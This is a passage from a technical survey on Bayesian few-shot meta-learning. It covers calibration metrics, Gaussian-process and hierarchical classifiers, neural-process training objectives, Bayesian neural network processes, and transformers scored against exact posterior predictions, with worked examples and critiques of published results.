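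That protocol goes back to *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels* (Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues, 2019), which introduced deep kernel transfer. They fitted the temperature on 3,000 tasks and got an ECE of 0.011 for their method on 5-shot CUB, compared with 0.187 in the table. Prototypical Networks did marginally better. On 1-shot CUB, deep kernel transfer scored 0.026, and both Prototypical Networks and plain MAML did better. So when each method had its own temperature, two point-estimate methods were at least as well calibrated as the Gaussian process.

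In the transfer setting, the validation classes come from CUB, as the test classes do, so a temperature fitted on them is already adjusted to birds. Someone applying a classifier to a new kind of image would have no such validation tasks, so the temperature-scaled transfer figures are probably optimistic.

### A posterior on functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. For regression with noise variance σ², the posterior at a query input x* has a closed form:

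$$\text{mean}=k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x^*,x^*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

K holds the kernel values between the support inputs, k<sub>*</sub> those between the support inputs and x*, and y the support labels.

The two-weight regression problem is a GP with kernel k(x, x′) = x<sub>1</sub>x′<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>x′<sub>2</sub>. Its one example at (1, 1) gives K = 2. The variance is 2 − 4/2.25 = 0.22 at the query (1, 1) and stays at 2 at (1, −1), where k<sub>*</sub> is zero. These are the exact values, both of which mean-field inference got wrong. The GP calculation doesn't use an explicit posterior over the weights, so it can't lose the correlation between them.

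The GP suits few-shot learning because the matrix it inverts grows with the number of support examples, not the number of weights. Conv-4 turns each image into 1,600 features, so a linear last layer for five classes has 8,000 weights, and their full covariance matrix has 64 million entries. The GP inverts a 25 × 25 matrix for each class.

In a deep kernel, a neural network maps images to features, and a simple kernel compares the features. The network's weights are shared across tasks and remain a point estimate. With the linear and cosine kernels used for most of the image experiments, the posterior over functions is equivalent to a posterior over the last layer alone, so it omits any uncertainty about which features suit a new task.

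### Deep kernel transfer

Patacchiola and colleagues learn the kernel by maximising the marginal likelihood of the support and query labels together, with no inner loop. This likelihood can be computed exactly for regression, but class labels are not Gaussian, so the closed form no longer applies. They therefore treat each class as a separate regression problem, labelling its members 1 and all other examples −1. This makes inference exact, but under a Gaussian label model that is plainly wrong.

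The variance formula does not contain the support labels y, so for a given kernel the function's variance is the same whether these labels agree or conflict. Deep kernel transfer discards even this variance, because it passes only the predictive mean through a logistic function.

The logistic function maps a mean of 1 to 0.73 and a mean of −1 to 0.27. If the five outputs are rescaled to sum to one, a query that all five regressions classify perfectly gets a confidence of only 0.40. On miniImageNet, an accuracy of 62.9% and an ECE of 0.287 imply an average confidence of about 0.34 if the classifier is underconfident throughout, which is consistent with this ceiling. On CUB, the same ceiling would imply an ECE of at least 0.37, but the reported ECE is 0.187. That figure and the maximum calibration error of 0.250 are both identical to those for feature transfer, so the reported ECE may well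 be a copying mistake.

### Pólya-Gamma augmentation

Snell and Zemel keep a label model made for classes. They rely on an identity for the logistic function g, published by Nicholas Polson, James Scott and Jesse Windle in 2013:

$$g(\psi)=\tfrac12\,e^{\psi/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\psi^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

The auxiliary variable ω has a Pólya-Gamma distribution. For any fixed ω, the expression is the exponential of a quadratic in ψ, so a logistic likelihood behaves like a Gaussian one. Gibbs sampling exploits this by alternating two draws:

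1. Given the current function values, draw a new ω for every logistic term.
2. Given these ω, draw new function values from a Gaussian posterior, which has a closed form.

The only approximation in this procedure is that the chain is finite. Snell and Zemel ran 20 chains in parallel, each for one step during training and 50 steps at test time.

The identity works for two classes. For five, they replace the softmax with the one-vs-each likelihood, a product of logistic comparisons between the true class i and each other class:

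$$\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}\;\ge\;\prod_{j\neq i}g(f_i-f_j).$$

The approximate step is replacing the softmax with the one-vs-each product, which makes each label count for too much. When all five class scores are equal, the softmax gives the true class 0.2 and the product gives 0.0625. When the true class leads every other by 2, they give 0.65 and 0.60. One label therefore shifts the odds toward the second set of scores by a factor of 3.2 under the softmax and 9.6 under one-vs-each. Snell and Zemel acknowledge that likelihoods of this type can produce posteriors that are too concentrated, because they treat dependent comparisons as independent evidence, but leave the analysis to future work.

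One experiment compared each method's posterior with the softmax model by computing an ELBO, where a higher value means a closer match. It used two features of the Iris flower data, with 1 to 30 examples per class. One-vs-each did well on ELBO, accuracy and Brier score, but the Gaussian label model had the best ECE up to 15 examples per class. In that range, which is the one that matters for few-shot learning, the method that matched the softmax model well was therefore not the best calibrated.

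### The logistic-softmax likelihood

Another label model replaces the exponentials in the softmax with logistic functions:

$$p(y=i\mid f)=\frac{g(f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j g(f_j/\tau)}.$$

Three sets of auxiliary variables (gamma, Poisson and Pólya-Gamma) give the logistic-softmax likelihood closed-form conditional distributions without approximation. The original version, with τ = 1, is underconfident even before it is fitted to data. A logistic function cannot exceed 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so if the other four scores in a five-class task are zero, the leading class gets a probability of at most 1/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or one third. In a simulation by Snell and Zemel with scores drawn from a standard Gaussian, confidence rarely exceeded 0.4.

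*Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood* adds the temperature τ, set to 0.2 or 0.5. This τ is part of the model and shapes the posterior, unlike the T that rescales finished outputs. The paper also proves that shifting all scores far below zero turns the likelihood into an ordinary softmax. It therefore trains its marginal-likelihood models with a prior mean of zero and tests them with a mean of −5. This raised accuracy by up to one percentage point, but the model that makes the predictions differs slightly from the one used to learn the kernel.

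To avoid slow sampling, the paper replaces the Gibbs sampler with a mean-field approximation that needs only two update steps. The approximation treats the function values as independent of the Poisson and Pólya-Gamma variables but keeps the correlations between images, a much milder assumption than treating every weight as independent. The paper compares the approximation's accuracy and ECE with the sampler's, but it doesn't compare the widths of their posteriors.

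| Method | Label model | Inference for function values | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel transfer | Gaussian noise around ±1, approximate | Closed form, exact | From the mean only |
| One-vs-each GP | Stands in for the softmax, approximate | Gibbs sampling, exact in the limit | Averaged over the posterior |
| Logistic-softmax GP | A model in its own right | Gibbs sampling, exact in the limit | Averaged over the posterior |
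| Mean-field logistic-softmax GP | A model in its own right | Variational, approximate | Averaged over the approximation |

Exact inference does not guarantee calibration. In the table, the logistic-softmax GP has an ECE of 0.371 on CUB when trained on the marginal likelihood and 0.024 when trained on the query labels, using the same sampler both times.

### A distribution over the prior

GP classifiers leave most of the network without a posterior. Kim and Hospedales (2024), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Few-Shot Meta Learning*, give every weight one, as ABML does, and also keep a distribution over the prior itself. The task weights φ<sub>j</sub> follow N(μ, Σ), and the shared parameters are θ = (μ, Σ). The approximate posterior over θ is normal-inverse-Wishart:

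$$\Sigma\sim\mathcal{IW}(V_0,n_0),\qquad \mu\mid\Sigma\sim\mathcal N(m_0,\Sigma/l_0).$$

The inverse-Wishart is a standard distribution over covariance matrices, and a larger n<sub>0</sub> makes it more concentrated. With this choice, the average KL divergence from a task's Gaussian to the uncertain prior has a formula. One training update goes as follows:

1. Run a few steps of gradient descent with added noise on the task's data. The method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, approximately samples from the posterior under a flat prior.
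2. Record the mean m̄ and the precision Ā of the visited weights, and treat the log-likelihood as a quadratic function with that peak and curvature.
3. Combine it with the prior to get the task's Gaussian, with covariance V and mean m:

$$V=(\bar A+n_0V_0^{-1})^{-1},\qquad m=V(\bar A\,\bar m+n_0V_0^{-1}m_0).$$

4. Adjust m<sub>0</sub>, V<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>0</sub> to lower the loss of weights drawn from this Gaussian plus the KL term.

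Because the update treats m̄ and Ā as constants, it needs no derivatives through the inner loop and uses far less memory than MAML. The formula adds precisions as in the two-weight problem, but all the matrices are diagonal, so the approximation is again mean-field.

The quadratic step is less reliable than the algebra around it. In the two-weight problem, the single example fixes the sum of the weights, but a flat prior does not constrain their difference, so the difference would drift for as long as the sampler ran. If Ā is the reciprocal of each weight's variance, Ā would shrink towards zero and the task's Gaussian would return to the prior, giving a variance of 1 when the exact value is 0.56. In a network with more weights than examples, the reported width must therefore depend on how long the sampler runs.

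At test time, Kim and Hospedales use single values for both μ and Σ. The optimal l<sub>0</sub> is infinite, which reduces μ to one value, and they replace Σ with the mode of its distribution, V<sub>0</sub>/(n<sub>0</sub> + d + 2) for d weights. They then fit a Gaussian over the weights to the support set using the ELBO and average the predictions of networks sampled from it. In training, the average prior precision is n<sub>0</sub>/V<sub>0</sub>, which implies a variance of V<sub>0</sub>/n<sub>0</sub>. Because an inverse-Wishart requires n<sub>0</sub> > d − 1, the prior variance at test time can be as little as about half the variance implied in training.

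### Accuracy and ECE on the same backbones

The cleanest accuracy comparison uses DINO, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels. Prototypical Networks and the hierarchical model use the same DINO backbone, and both assign each image to the nearest class average. The hierarchical model is 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate in ten of twelve comparisons, such as 98.7% against 98.4% on 5-shot miniImageNet with the larger backbone. The other two gains, 1.0 and 1.7 points, are on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small images. Adding the method to FEAT, a network that processes the whole support set at once, raises accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

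An earlier version of *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Deep Few-Shot Meta Learning* (Kim and Hospedales, 2023) lists 72.9% accuracy for its model on 5-shot miniImageNet with a Conv-4 network, against 72.6% for MetaQDA, a Bayesian classifier on top of fixed features. With WRN-28-10, a much larger residual network, the accuracies are 84.8% and 84.3%.

Kim and Hospedales report ECE on miniImageNet before and after temperature scaling, using 20 bins. The values below are percentages, so 1.0 corresponds to 0.010 in the earlier table. SimpleShot is a nearest-class-average classifier.

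| Backbone and method | 1-shot | 1-shot, scaled | 5-shot | 5-shot, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4, linear classifier | 8.54 | 3.56 | 7.48 | 2.88 |
| Conv-4, SimpleShot | 33.45 | 3.82 | 45.81 | 3.35 |
| Conv-4, MetaQDA | 4.32 | 2.33 | 2.92 | 0.45 |
| Conv-4, hierarchical model | 2.68 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| WRN-28-10, SimpleShot | 39.56 | 4.05 | 55.68 | 1.80 |
| WRN-28-10, MetaQDA | 30.68 | 2.71 | 15.86 | 0.74 |
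| WRN-28-10, hierarchical model | 10.79 | 2.03 | 7.11 | 0.65 |

The hierarchical model has the lowest ECE in every column for both backbones. Its lead is large without temperature scaling, but fitting a single temperature removes most of it. On 5-shot WRN-28-10, scaling reduces SimpleShot's ECE from 55.68 to 1.80, well below the hierarchical model's unscaled 7.11. The remaining lead over MetaQDA is 0.09 points. At least by this measure, a user with validation tasks gains more from a temperature than from a posterior over all the weights. The Bayesian model's lower unscaled ECE is still useful when there are no validation tasks for fitting a temperature.

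The table doesn't isolate the effect of the Bayesian part, because no row uses the same network and classification rule without it. The larger backbone is more accurate but worse calibrated before scaling, with an ECE of 7.11 compared with 1.88 for the smaller one.

The ECE comparison does not include the pretrained transformers, for which ECE would be hard to interpret anyway. A classifier that is right 98.7% of the time and always assigns its prediction a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0.013, lower than Bayesian MAML's 0.018 on CUB. The 5-way tasks that separated methods in 2018 are now too easy to show much about uncertainty in strong pretrained models.

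### What ECE measures and misses

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive ECE, because the accuracy in each bin is estimated from a limited number of predictions. With ten bins and confidences spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, such a classifier has an expected ECE of about 0.11 on one task with 75 query images, and about 0.002 on the 225,000 predictions from 3,000 such tasks. Doubling the number of bins raises both figures by roughly 40%. Differences such as 0.005 against 0.008 are therefore close to the noise floor, even ignoring variation between training runs. Neither of the two papers behind the first table gives error bars for ECE.

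Weighting bins by size also hides errors in the small ones. The mean-field GP trained on query labels has an ECE of 0.018 on CUB but a maximum calibration error of 0.223, so confidence and accuracy differ by 22 points in a bin that holds at most 8% of the predictions.

Pooling the tasks loses more information than binning does. For example, a classifier might report a confidence of 0.70 for every query image in two tasks of 100 images each, even though the support set is clear in one task and ambiguous in the other.

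| Task | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear support set | 0.70 | 90 of 100 | 0.20 too low |
| Ambiguous support set | 0.70 | 50 of 100 | 0.20 too high |
| Both together | 0.70 | 140 of 200 | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, although the classifier's confidence is off by 20 points on every task. Temperature scaling can't fix this, since a single temperature moves the confidence in both tasks in the same direction. The NLL does reflect the error. If the remaining probability is split evenly over the other four classes, the NLL is 1.03, and it would fall to 0.93 with confidences of 0.90 and 0.50. The pooled ECE would be zero in both cases.

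The main reason to keep a posterior in few-shot learning is to tell ambiguous support sets from clear ones, which pooled ECE does not measure. Averaging the ECE of single tasks does not solve this with 75 query images per task, because the noise floor is 0.11. A larger query set would lower the floor. miniImageNet has 600 images per class, so a 5-shot task could use 2,975 query images, which would bring the floor down to about 0.02. Researchers could also group the tasks by a measure of ambiguity and compute ECE within each group.

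A low ECE does not always mean that the confidence is informative, as the predictor that gives every class 20% shows. If Baseline++ reported 78.5% confidence for every prediction on CUB, its ECE would drop from 0.421 to nearly zero, but its confidence would be less informative.

Snell and Zemel also tested the classifiers on images with heavy noise added. On the transfer task, Relation Network had an accuracy of 20.00% and a Brier score of 0.800, the same as a uniform guess over five classes, which is perfectly calibrated. Bayesian MAML, which had an ECE of 0.048 on the clean images, had an accuracy of 20.5% on the noisy ones, and its Brier score of 0.949 was worse than that of a uniform guess.

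## Comparing the approximation with the true posterior: neural processes and Bayesian neural networks

Calibration scores cannot replace comparing an approximate posterior with a reference. Rochussen and Fortuin built such a reference for a small Bayesian neural network, and others have scored transformers against exact Bayesian predictions. Both kinds of model use the idea behind neural processes, a family of few-shot learners introduced in 2018 that infer a new task in a single pass through a network.

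### How a neural process works

Marta Garnelo and colleagues introduced neural processes, whose papers call the support set the context set and the query set the target set. The version with a latent variable handles a task in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns each support pair (x, y) into a vector, and the model averages these vectors, so the order of the examples has no effect.
2. Another network turns the average into the mean and variances of a Gaussian q(z | S) over a vector z.
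3. A decoder network takes a sample of z and a query input x*, and returns a mean and a variance for the label y*.

The latent vector z takes the place of the task parameters φ, and the network weights are the shared parameters θ. Each sample of z gives a whole curve, and the prediction averages over samples.

The conditional neural process is a simpler version that passes the averaged vector straight to the decoder. This amounts to a point estimate of z, although the decoder can still report a large variance for y*. In the one-point sine task, a conditional neural process could correctly give the label at x = π/2 a standard deviation of 1.45, but it could not represent that the height at π/2 determines the height at −π/2. Ashman, Rochussen and Weller (2023) explain in *Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning* that averaging over a shared z preserves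 such dependencies between query inputs.

### An objective that is no longer a lower bound

The natural training objective is an ELBO in which the posterior given the support set serves as the prior, and the query labels update it:

$$\log p(Q\mid S)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid S,Q)}\big[\log p(Q\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid S,Q)\,\|\,p(z\mid S)\big).$$

This bound contains p(z | S), the true posterior given the support set, which nobody can compute for a neural decoder. Garnelo and colleagues put the encoder's own estimate in its place:

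$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NP}}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid S,Q)}\big[\log p(Q\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid S,Q)\,\|\,q(z\mid S)\big).$$

Wang, Federici and van Hoof (2025), in *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization*, write the difference between the two objectives as

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NP}}-\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid S,Q)}\Big[\log\frac{q(z\mid S)}{p(z\mid S)}\Big],$$

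which can be positive or negative. The new objective can therefore exceed the log-likelihood that it should stay below.

For example, let z be a single number with prior N(0, 1), and let each label equal z plus noise of variance 0.25. Suppose the support label and the query label are both 1. The true posterior given the support label is N(0.8, 0.2), and the log-likelihood of the query label is −0.56. Now suppose an encoder returns N(1, 0.01) whether or not its input includes the query label. The KL term in its neural-process objective is zero, and the objective is −0.25. The true ELBO for this encoder is −1.37, because N(1, 0.01) is much narrower than the true posterior.

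Averaging over many tasks reduces this problem. In this example, an encoder that always centres a Gaussian of variance 0.01 on the support label would score −1.25 on average, compared with −1.02 for the exact posterior. *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* (2020) explains this by defining a separate model for each support set, with q(z | S) as its prior. The objective is a valid bound for that collection of models, so it bounds the log-probability that the neural process gives to the query labels at test time.

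But the encoder's estimates are not guaranteed to correspond to a single Bayesian model. When tasks are drawn from a model's prior, its posteriors after one example average to that prior, and so do its posteriors after ten. The encoder's estimates may not average to the same distribution in both cases, and then they cannot all be posteriors of one prior.

### Remedies for the objective

Neural processes trained in this way often underfit, and the decoder can learn to ignore z. Jeon, Park and Kim (2025), in *Neural Variational Dropout Processes*, observed this collapse in their experiments. They suspect it happens because the decoder trains on samples from q(z | S, Q), which depends on the labels it has to predict, but receives samples from q(z | S) at test time. Their method instead draws training samples from the support set's distribution and reverses the KL term. The "prior" in that term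 then depends on the query labels, so their objective is not a lower bound on the marginal likelihood either.

VERSA, which Jonathan Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2018, drops the bound altogether. A network reads the support set and returns a Gaussian over the weights of the classifier's last layer. Training maximises the log-probability of the query labels after averaging over B samples:

$$\log\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p(Q\mid\phi_b),\qquad \phi_b\sim q(\phi\mid S).$$

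This objective doesn't involve the unknown posterior, and it measures the quality of the predictions a user sees. With B = 1 it is VAMPIRE's outer loss, for which a point estimate is at least as good as any distribution. Using more samples weakens the pull towards a point estimate but does not remove it, because the log of an average over few samples is too low on average, especially when the samples disagree. Jeon and colleagues warn that VERSA's posterior can collapse because no prior counteracts this pull. Ashman and colleagues add that this objective makes the encoder's weights part of the model, which makes overfitting more likely.

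In 2023, Michael Volpp and colleagues kept the variational approach but replaced the single Gaussian over z with a mixture of Gaussians, which could give each of the three curves in the one-point sine task its own component.

Wang and colleagues treat the encoder's Gaussian openly as a learned prior p(z | S) and fit the resulting model by expectation maximisation. This algorithm alternates between estimating the posterior under the current parameters and improving the parameters given that estimate. One round works as follows:

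1. Draw B samples of z from the current p(z | S).
2. Weight each sample by the probability it gives to the task's labels, and rescale the weights to sum to one. The weighted samples stand in for the posterior given all the labels.
3. Adjust θ to raise the weighted average of log p(labels | z) + log p(z | S).

If the weighted samples represented the posterior exactly, no round could lower the likelihood. With only a few samples, this guarantee is approximate. Wang and colleagues prove that with one sample (B = 1) the Gaussian shrinks to a point and the method becomes a conditional neural process. They used eight samples for images.

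The table gives their test log-likelihoods per label, averaged over five runs. Higher values are better. The first three columns use curves drawn from Gaussian processes with different kernels, and the last two use image completion, which means predicting missing pixels.

| Training objective | Matérn | Squared exponential | Periodic | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural process, original | −0.225 | −0.183 | −0.611 | 0.73 | 2.03 |
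| Conditional neural process | 0.295 | 0.463 | −0.533 | 0.99 | 2.53 |
| Predictive likelihood | 0.303 | 0.439 | −0.547 | 0.99 | 2.41 |
| Expectation maximisation | 0.305 | 0.493 | −0.532 | 1.02 | 2.60 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.821 | 1.18 | 0.833 | – | – |

The original objective is clearly the worst. The other three are within one standard deviation of each other on the Matérn curves. The conditional neural process matches or beats predictive likelihood in four of the five columns, so a distribution over z contributed little to this score.

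The last row gives the exact Bayesian answer, and even the best network falls short of it by 0.5 to 1.4 nats per label. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to correlations between labels, which the exact calculation uses and the networks can represent only through z. Adding attention layers narrowed the gap considerably.

On MNIST, the total variance of z collapsed under expectation maximisation and was extremely low under predictive likelihood. On more varied image collections, expectation maximisation gave larger variances, which mostly fell as the number of support pixels grew. A true posterior would show the same trend, but this does not establish that the variances are the right size. The scale of z is arbitrary because the decoder can rescale it, so only a comparison with the posterior under the same decoder could show whether they are.

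### The Bayesian neural network process

Rochussen and Fortuin replace the abstract vector z with the decoder's weights. Their Bayesian neural network process (BNNP) has an explicit Gaussian prior over these weights, so there is a definite true posterior to approximate. Ashman and colleagues had tried an earlier version that trained only the inference procedure. In plots, that version gave sensible predictions after training on a single data set, while a convolutional conditional neural process did not.

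The BNNP infers the weights one layer at a time:

1. An inference network for the layer reads each support pair and returns, for every unit, a pseudo-observation (an invented output for that unit) and a noise level for it. The last layer uses the real labels.
2. The model treats the layer as a linear regression from its inputs to these pseudo-observations, which gives a Gaussian posterior in closed form.
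3. The model draws the layer's weights from this posterior, passes the support inputs through them, and moves on to the next layer.

For the weights that feed one unit, with prior mean μ and covariance Σ, the posterior covariance C and mean m follow the same formula as in the two-weight problem:

$$C^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}+\Phi^\top\Lambda\Phi,\qquad m=C\big(\Sigma^{-1}\mu+\Phi^\top\Lambda\,\hat y\big).$$

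Φ contains the layer's inputs for the support examples, ŷ contains the pseudo-observations, and Λ has the inverse noise variances on its diagonal. Each layer's posterior is Gaussian given the weights of the layers before it, but the joint distribution of all the weights is not Gaussian.

Suppose a tiny network models y as φ<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>2</sub>x plus noise of variance 0.25, with standard Gaussian priors on both weights and the single example y = 1 at x = 1. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the prediction unchanged, so the posterior has two peaks. Exact regression gives N(0.8, 0.2) for φ<sub>2</sub> when φ<sub>1</sub> = 1 and N(−0.8, 0.2) when φ<sub>1</sub> = −1. A layer-by-layer posterior covers both peaks if it leaves φ<sub>1</sub> uncertain enough. A single Gaussian over both weights either covers one peak or spreads across the gap between them.

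Rochussen and Fortuin also trained separately on each part of their objective, the ELBO of the support set and the log-probability of the query labels. With the ELBO alone, training on step functions and sawtooth curves left the prior close to the standard one it started from. With the query term alone, which is VERSA's objective, the model learned a poor description of the data or training failed numerically. They used 8 to 32 samples to keep the bias of the query term small.

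Another variant averaged the log-probabilities instead of the probabilities, as VAMPIRE does. It gave reasonable results but was never quite as good. Rochussen and Fortuin derive the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\phi\mid S)}\big[\log p(Q\mid\phi)\big]=\log q(Q\mid S)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi\mid S)\,\|\,q(\phi\mid S,Q)\big).$$

Here q(φ | S, Q) is q(φ | S) after a Bayesian update on the query labels. The KL term penalises a posterior that the query labels would change, even if its uncertainty was correct. In the two-weight problem with a query at (1, −1), the penalty is 6.9 nats, the difference between the exact posterior's scores under the two rules (−8.7 and −1.8).

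### Reading off the KL divergence

Because the ELBO falls short of the log marginal likelihood by exactly the KL divergence to the true posterior, anyone who can estimate the log marginal likelihood can obtain this divergence by subtraction. Rochussen and Fortuin did this in three steps:

1. They drew the weights of a network with two hidden layers of 20 units from its prior, computed its outputs at 21 to 42 random inputs, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
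2. They drew 10 million sets of weights from the same prior and averaged the probabilities these gave to the data, which estimates the marginal likelihood.
3. They fitted each approximation with the prior held fixed, estimated its ELBO from 10,000 samples, and took the difference.

The data come from the model's own prior, so a badly chosen prior cannot distort the comparison, which covered 40 assumed noise levels between 0.01 and 10. The methods were mean-field inference, three Gaussian families with correlations (within each unit, within each layer, or among all weights), an inducing-point method, and two versions of the BNNP, one trained only on the test data and the other on 50,000 data sets from the same prior. The inducing-point method, by Sebastian Ober and Laurence Aitchison, also works layer by layer, but it optimises pseudo-observations at a few invented inputs (ten in this test).

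Rochussen and Fortuin show in plots that the BNNP came close to the true posterior, and they judge the inducing-point method accurate enough to choose a noise level by its ELBO. All methods got worse as the assumed noise shrank, especially the mean-field method and the three correlated Gaussians. The ELBOs of these four methods therefore peaked above the true noise level of 0.1, for the same reason that the mean-field ELBO overestimated the noise in the two-weight problem.

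They describe the Gaussian with correlations among all weights as very poor, even though its family contains the other three. The best Gaussian in this family is at least as good as the best in the others, so a poor result means either that no Gaussian suits this posterior or that the optimiser stopped far from the best one. This method was the least stable to train, and its initial learning rate was a tenth of the mean-field method's.

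Part of the KL divergence may have no effect on predictions. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so with two layers of 20 units the posterior can have up to (20!)² equivalent peaks. A Gaussian that matched one peak perfectly and missed the others would have a KL divergence of log (20!)², or about 85 nats, from the true posterior but would still make exact predictions. The figure is lower when the peaks overlap, which happens when the data constrain the weights only loosely. Rochussen and Fortuin suggest that their method avoids this problem because each layer's regression is given the outputs of the previous layer.

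A small KL divergence, however, guarantees predictions close to those of the exact posterior. The same rule maps weights to predictions under both posteriors, so the KL divergence between their predictions is at most the KL divergence between the posteriors. This bound also holds for joint predictions of any number of query labels. In the two-weight problem, the mean-field posterior is 0.51 nats from the exact one, and its predictions for a single label are off by 0.03 nats at (1, 1) and 0.27 nats at (1, −1).

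The reference is least reliable at low noise, where the divergences are largest. Averaging over 10 million prior draws works only if some of them fit the data well. If the posterior occupies much less than a ten-millionth of the prior's probability (about 16 nats), the draws will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. With 21 to 42 points and little noise, that could easily happen. Every method's estimated KL divergence would then be too small by the same amount, so the ranking would not change. The test also uses only one data set, and the four repeated runs varied only the optimisation.

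### Six inference methods under two priors

The choice of inference method might not matter if the learned prior is good enough. Rochussen and Fortuin tested this by training a BNNP on each of four kinds of data to learn a prior, then running six inference methods under the learned prior and under a standard one. The standard prior gives every weight a mean of zero and a variance inversely proportional to the layer's width. For the three synthetic kinds of data (smooth curves from a Gaussian process, step functions and sawtooth curves), the network had two hidden layers of 48 units and the methods had the following settings.

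| Method | Approximation | Computation per task |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Gaussian fitted to weights along a gradient-descent path | 5,000 training steps, then 100 snapshots |
| Mean-field | Independent Gaussians | 75,000 steps |
| Inducing points | Layer by layer, 24 invented inputs | 75,000 steps |
| BNNP | Layer by layer, one pseudo-observation per example and unit | 75,000 steps |
| Langevin Monte Carlo | Samples | 250,000 steps, 48 samples kept |
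| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Samples | 5,000 proposals of 100 steps, 90 samples kept |

The fourth kind of data was rainfall over central Europe from 2010 to 2019, from the ERA5 weather records. Each task was one moment in time, with about 3,500 grid points, and the network predicted rain from latitude, longitude and air temperature. The support sets of the test tasks contained no points in Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. For this data, the comparison used versions of the two Monte Carlo methods that work on batches of examples.

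Rochussen and Fortuin scored predictions on 16 test data sets in each setting by log predictive density and mean absolute error. The learned prior almost always improved the scores, but the inference methods still differed considerably when using it. They conclude that a good prior does not remove the need for accurate inference. In the rainfall example, samples from the standard prior include negative rainfall, while samples from the learned prior look much like real weather maps.

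The spread between methods is good evidence that inference still matters, but it does not show how close each method is to the true posterior, because the experiment evaluates only predictions. The Monte Carlo runs are not a safe reference either, because on the synthetic data Rochussen and Fortuin tuned the step sizes so that the samplers accepted at least 99% of proposals. This keeps each move accurate but can make a chain slow to reach other peaks of the posterior.

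The comparison may also favour the BNNP, because each prior was trained with the BNNP's own approximate posterior. Every method assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.05, which was correct for the smooth and sawtooth curves but five times too large for the step functions.

A further experiment tested how well a prior can be learned from few tasks. For predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, there were only two training data sets, one of males and one of females, and the test data set contained infants. The best BNNP learned 80% of its prior parameters and kept the rest at standard values, while the fully learned prior overfitted. On gene-expression data from ten groups of mouse cells, the best BNNP learned 50% of its prior parameters.

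### Transformers scored against exact predictions

A transformer can learn to predict from examples without an explicit posterior. It is trained on many tasks simulated from a chosen prior, each written as a sequence of labelled examples, to maximise the log-probability of each next label. The exact posterior predictive distribution minimises the expected loss, which equals a constant plus the average KL divergence from the exact prediction to the transformer's.

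For squared error, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a classical identity. If M is the model's prediction for the function value f(x*), and M<sub>Bayes</sub> is the exact posterior mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x^*)-M)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(M_{\text{Bayes}}-M)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x^*)\mid S)\big].$$

Better training can shrink the gap between the model's prediction and the Bayesian prediction, but not the posterior variance, which depends only on the task and the support set. For a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention, Wakayama and Suzuki bound this gap in terms of the number and length of the training sequences. They also show that when test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs, the extra gap is at most proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

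A network trained with squared error returns only the mean. In the two-weight problem, a perfect one would have an expected squared error of 0.22 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1), but its output would not show this difference. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) train networks on simulated data sets to return parameter estimates, which under squared error also target the posterior mean. To estimate uncertainty, they use the bootstrap, passing resampled copies of the data set through the trained network and measuring how much the estimates vary. They prove that this works as data sets grow. With a single support example, every resampled copy is identical, so the bootstrap would give an uncertainty estimate of zero.

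Training on log-probability avoids this limitation because the transformer returns a full distribution for each label. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) tested such a model against Bayesian references. Each input sequence began with 20 data sets of 50 examples from related tasks, followed by the examples of the new task. The related data sets let the transformer infer the prior, as a hierarchical Bayesian model would. The tasks were linear and logistic regressions with eight weights, drawn from a Gaussian whose mean varied between −8 and 8 across sequences.

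For linear regression the exact prediction has a formula. For logistic regression, Zhu and colleagues used long Monte Carlo runs that knew the true prior. They measured the KL divergence between the transformer's predictions and these references, with the following results:

- In linear regression, the divergence was negligible for every support-set size when the prior mean lay in the training range. It closely matched that of a hierarchical Monte Carlo method that also had to infer the prior.
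- In logistic regression with 5 examples, the transformer matched the reference only if it received the related data sets. With 20 examples, a version without them caught up, as it should, because the data then outweigh the prior.
- The predictions were much closer to the reference than to those of a model that treats the related data sets as extra examples of the new task. The transformer therefore used them as information about the prior.

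They also replaced the Gaussian prior with Student's t-distributions, which produce extreme weights more often when the number of degrees of freedom is low. Training with about 20 degrees of freedom was enough for tests with as few as about 2.7, but accuracy fell when the test prior had no finite variance or mean. The hierarchical Monte Carlo method failed in almost the same cases. After training on sufficiently heavy tails, the transformer came close to the reference in all cases. A variational method with the correct model hardly improved when its prior included the heavier tails.

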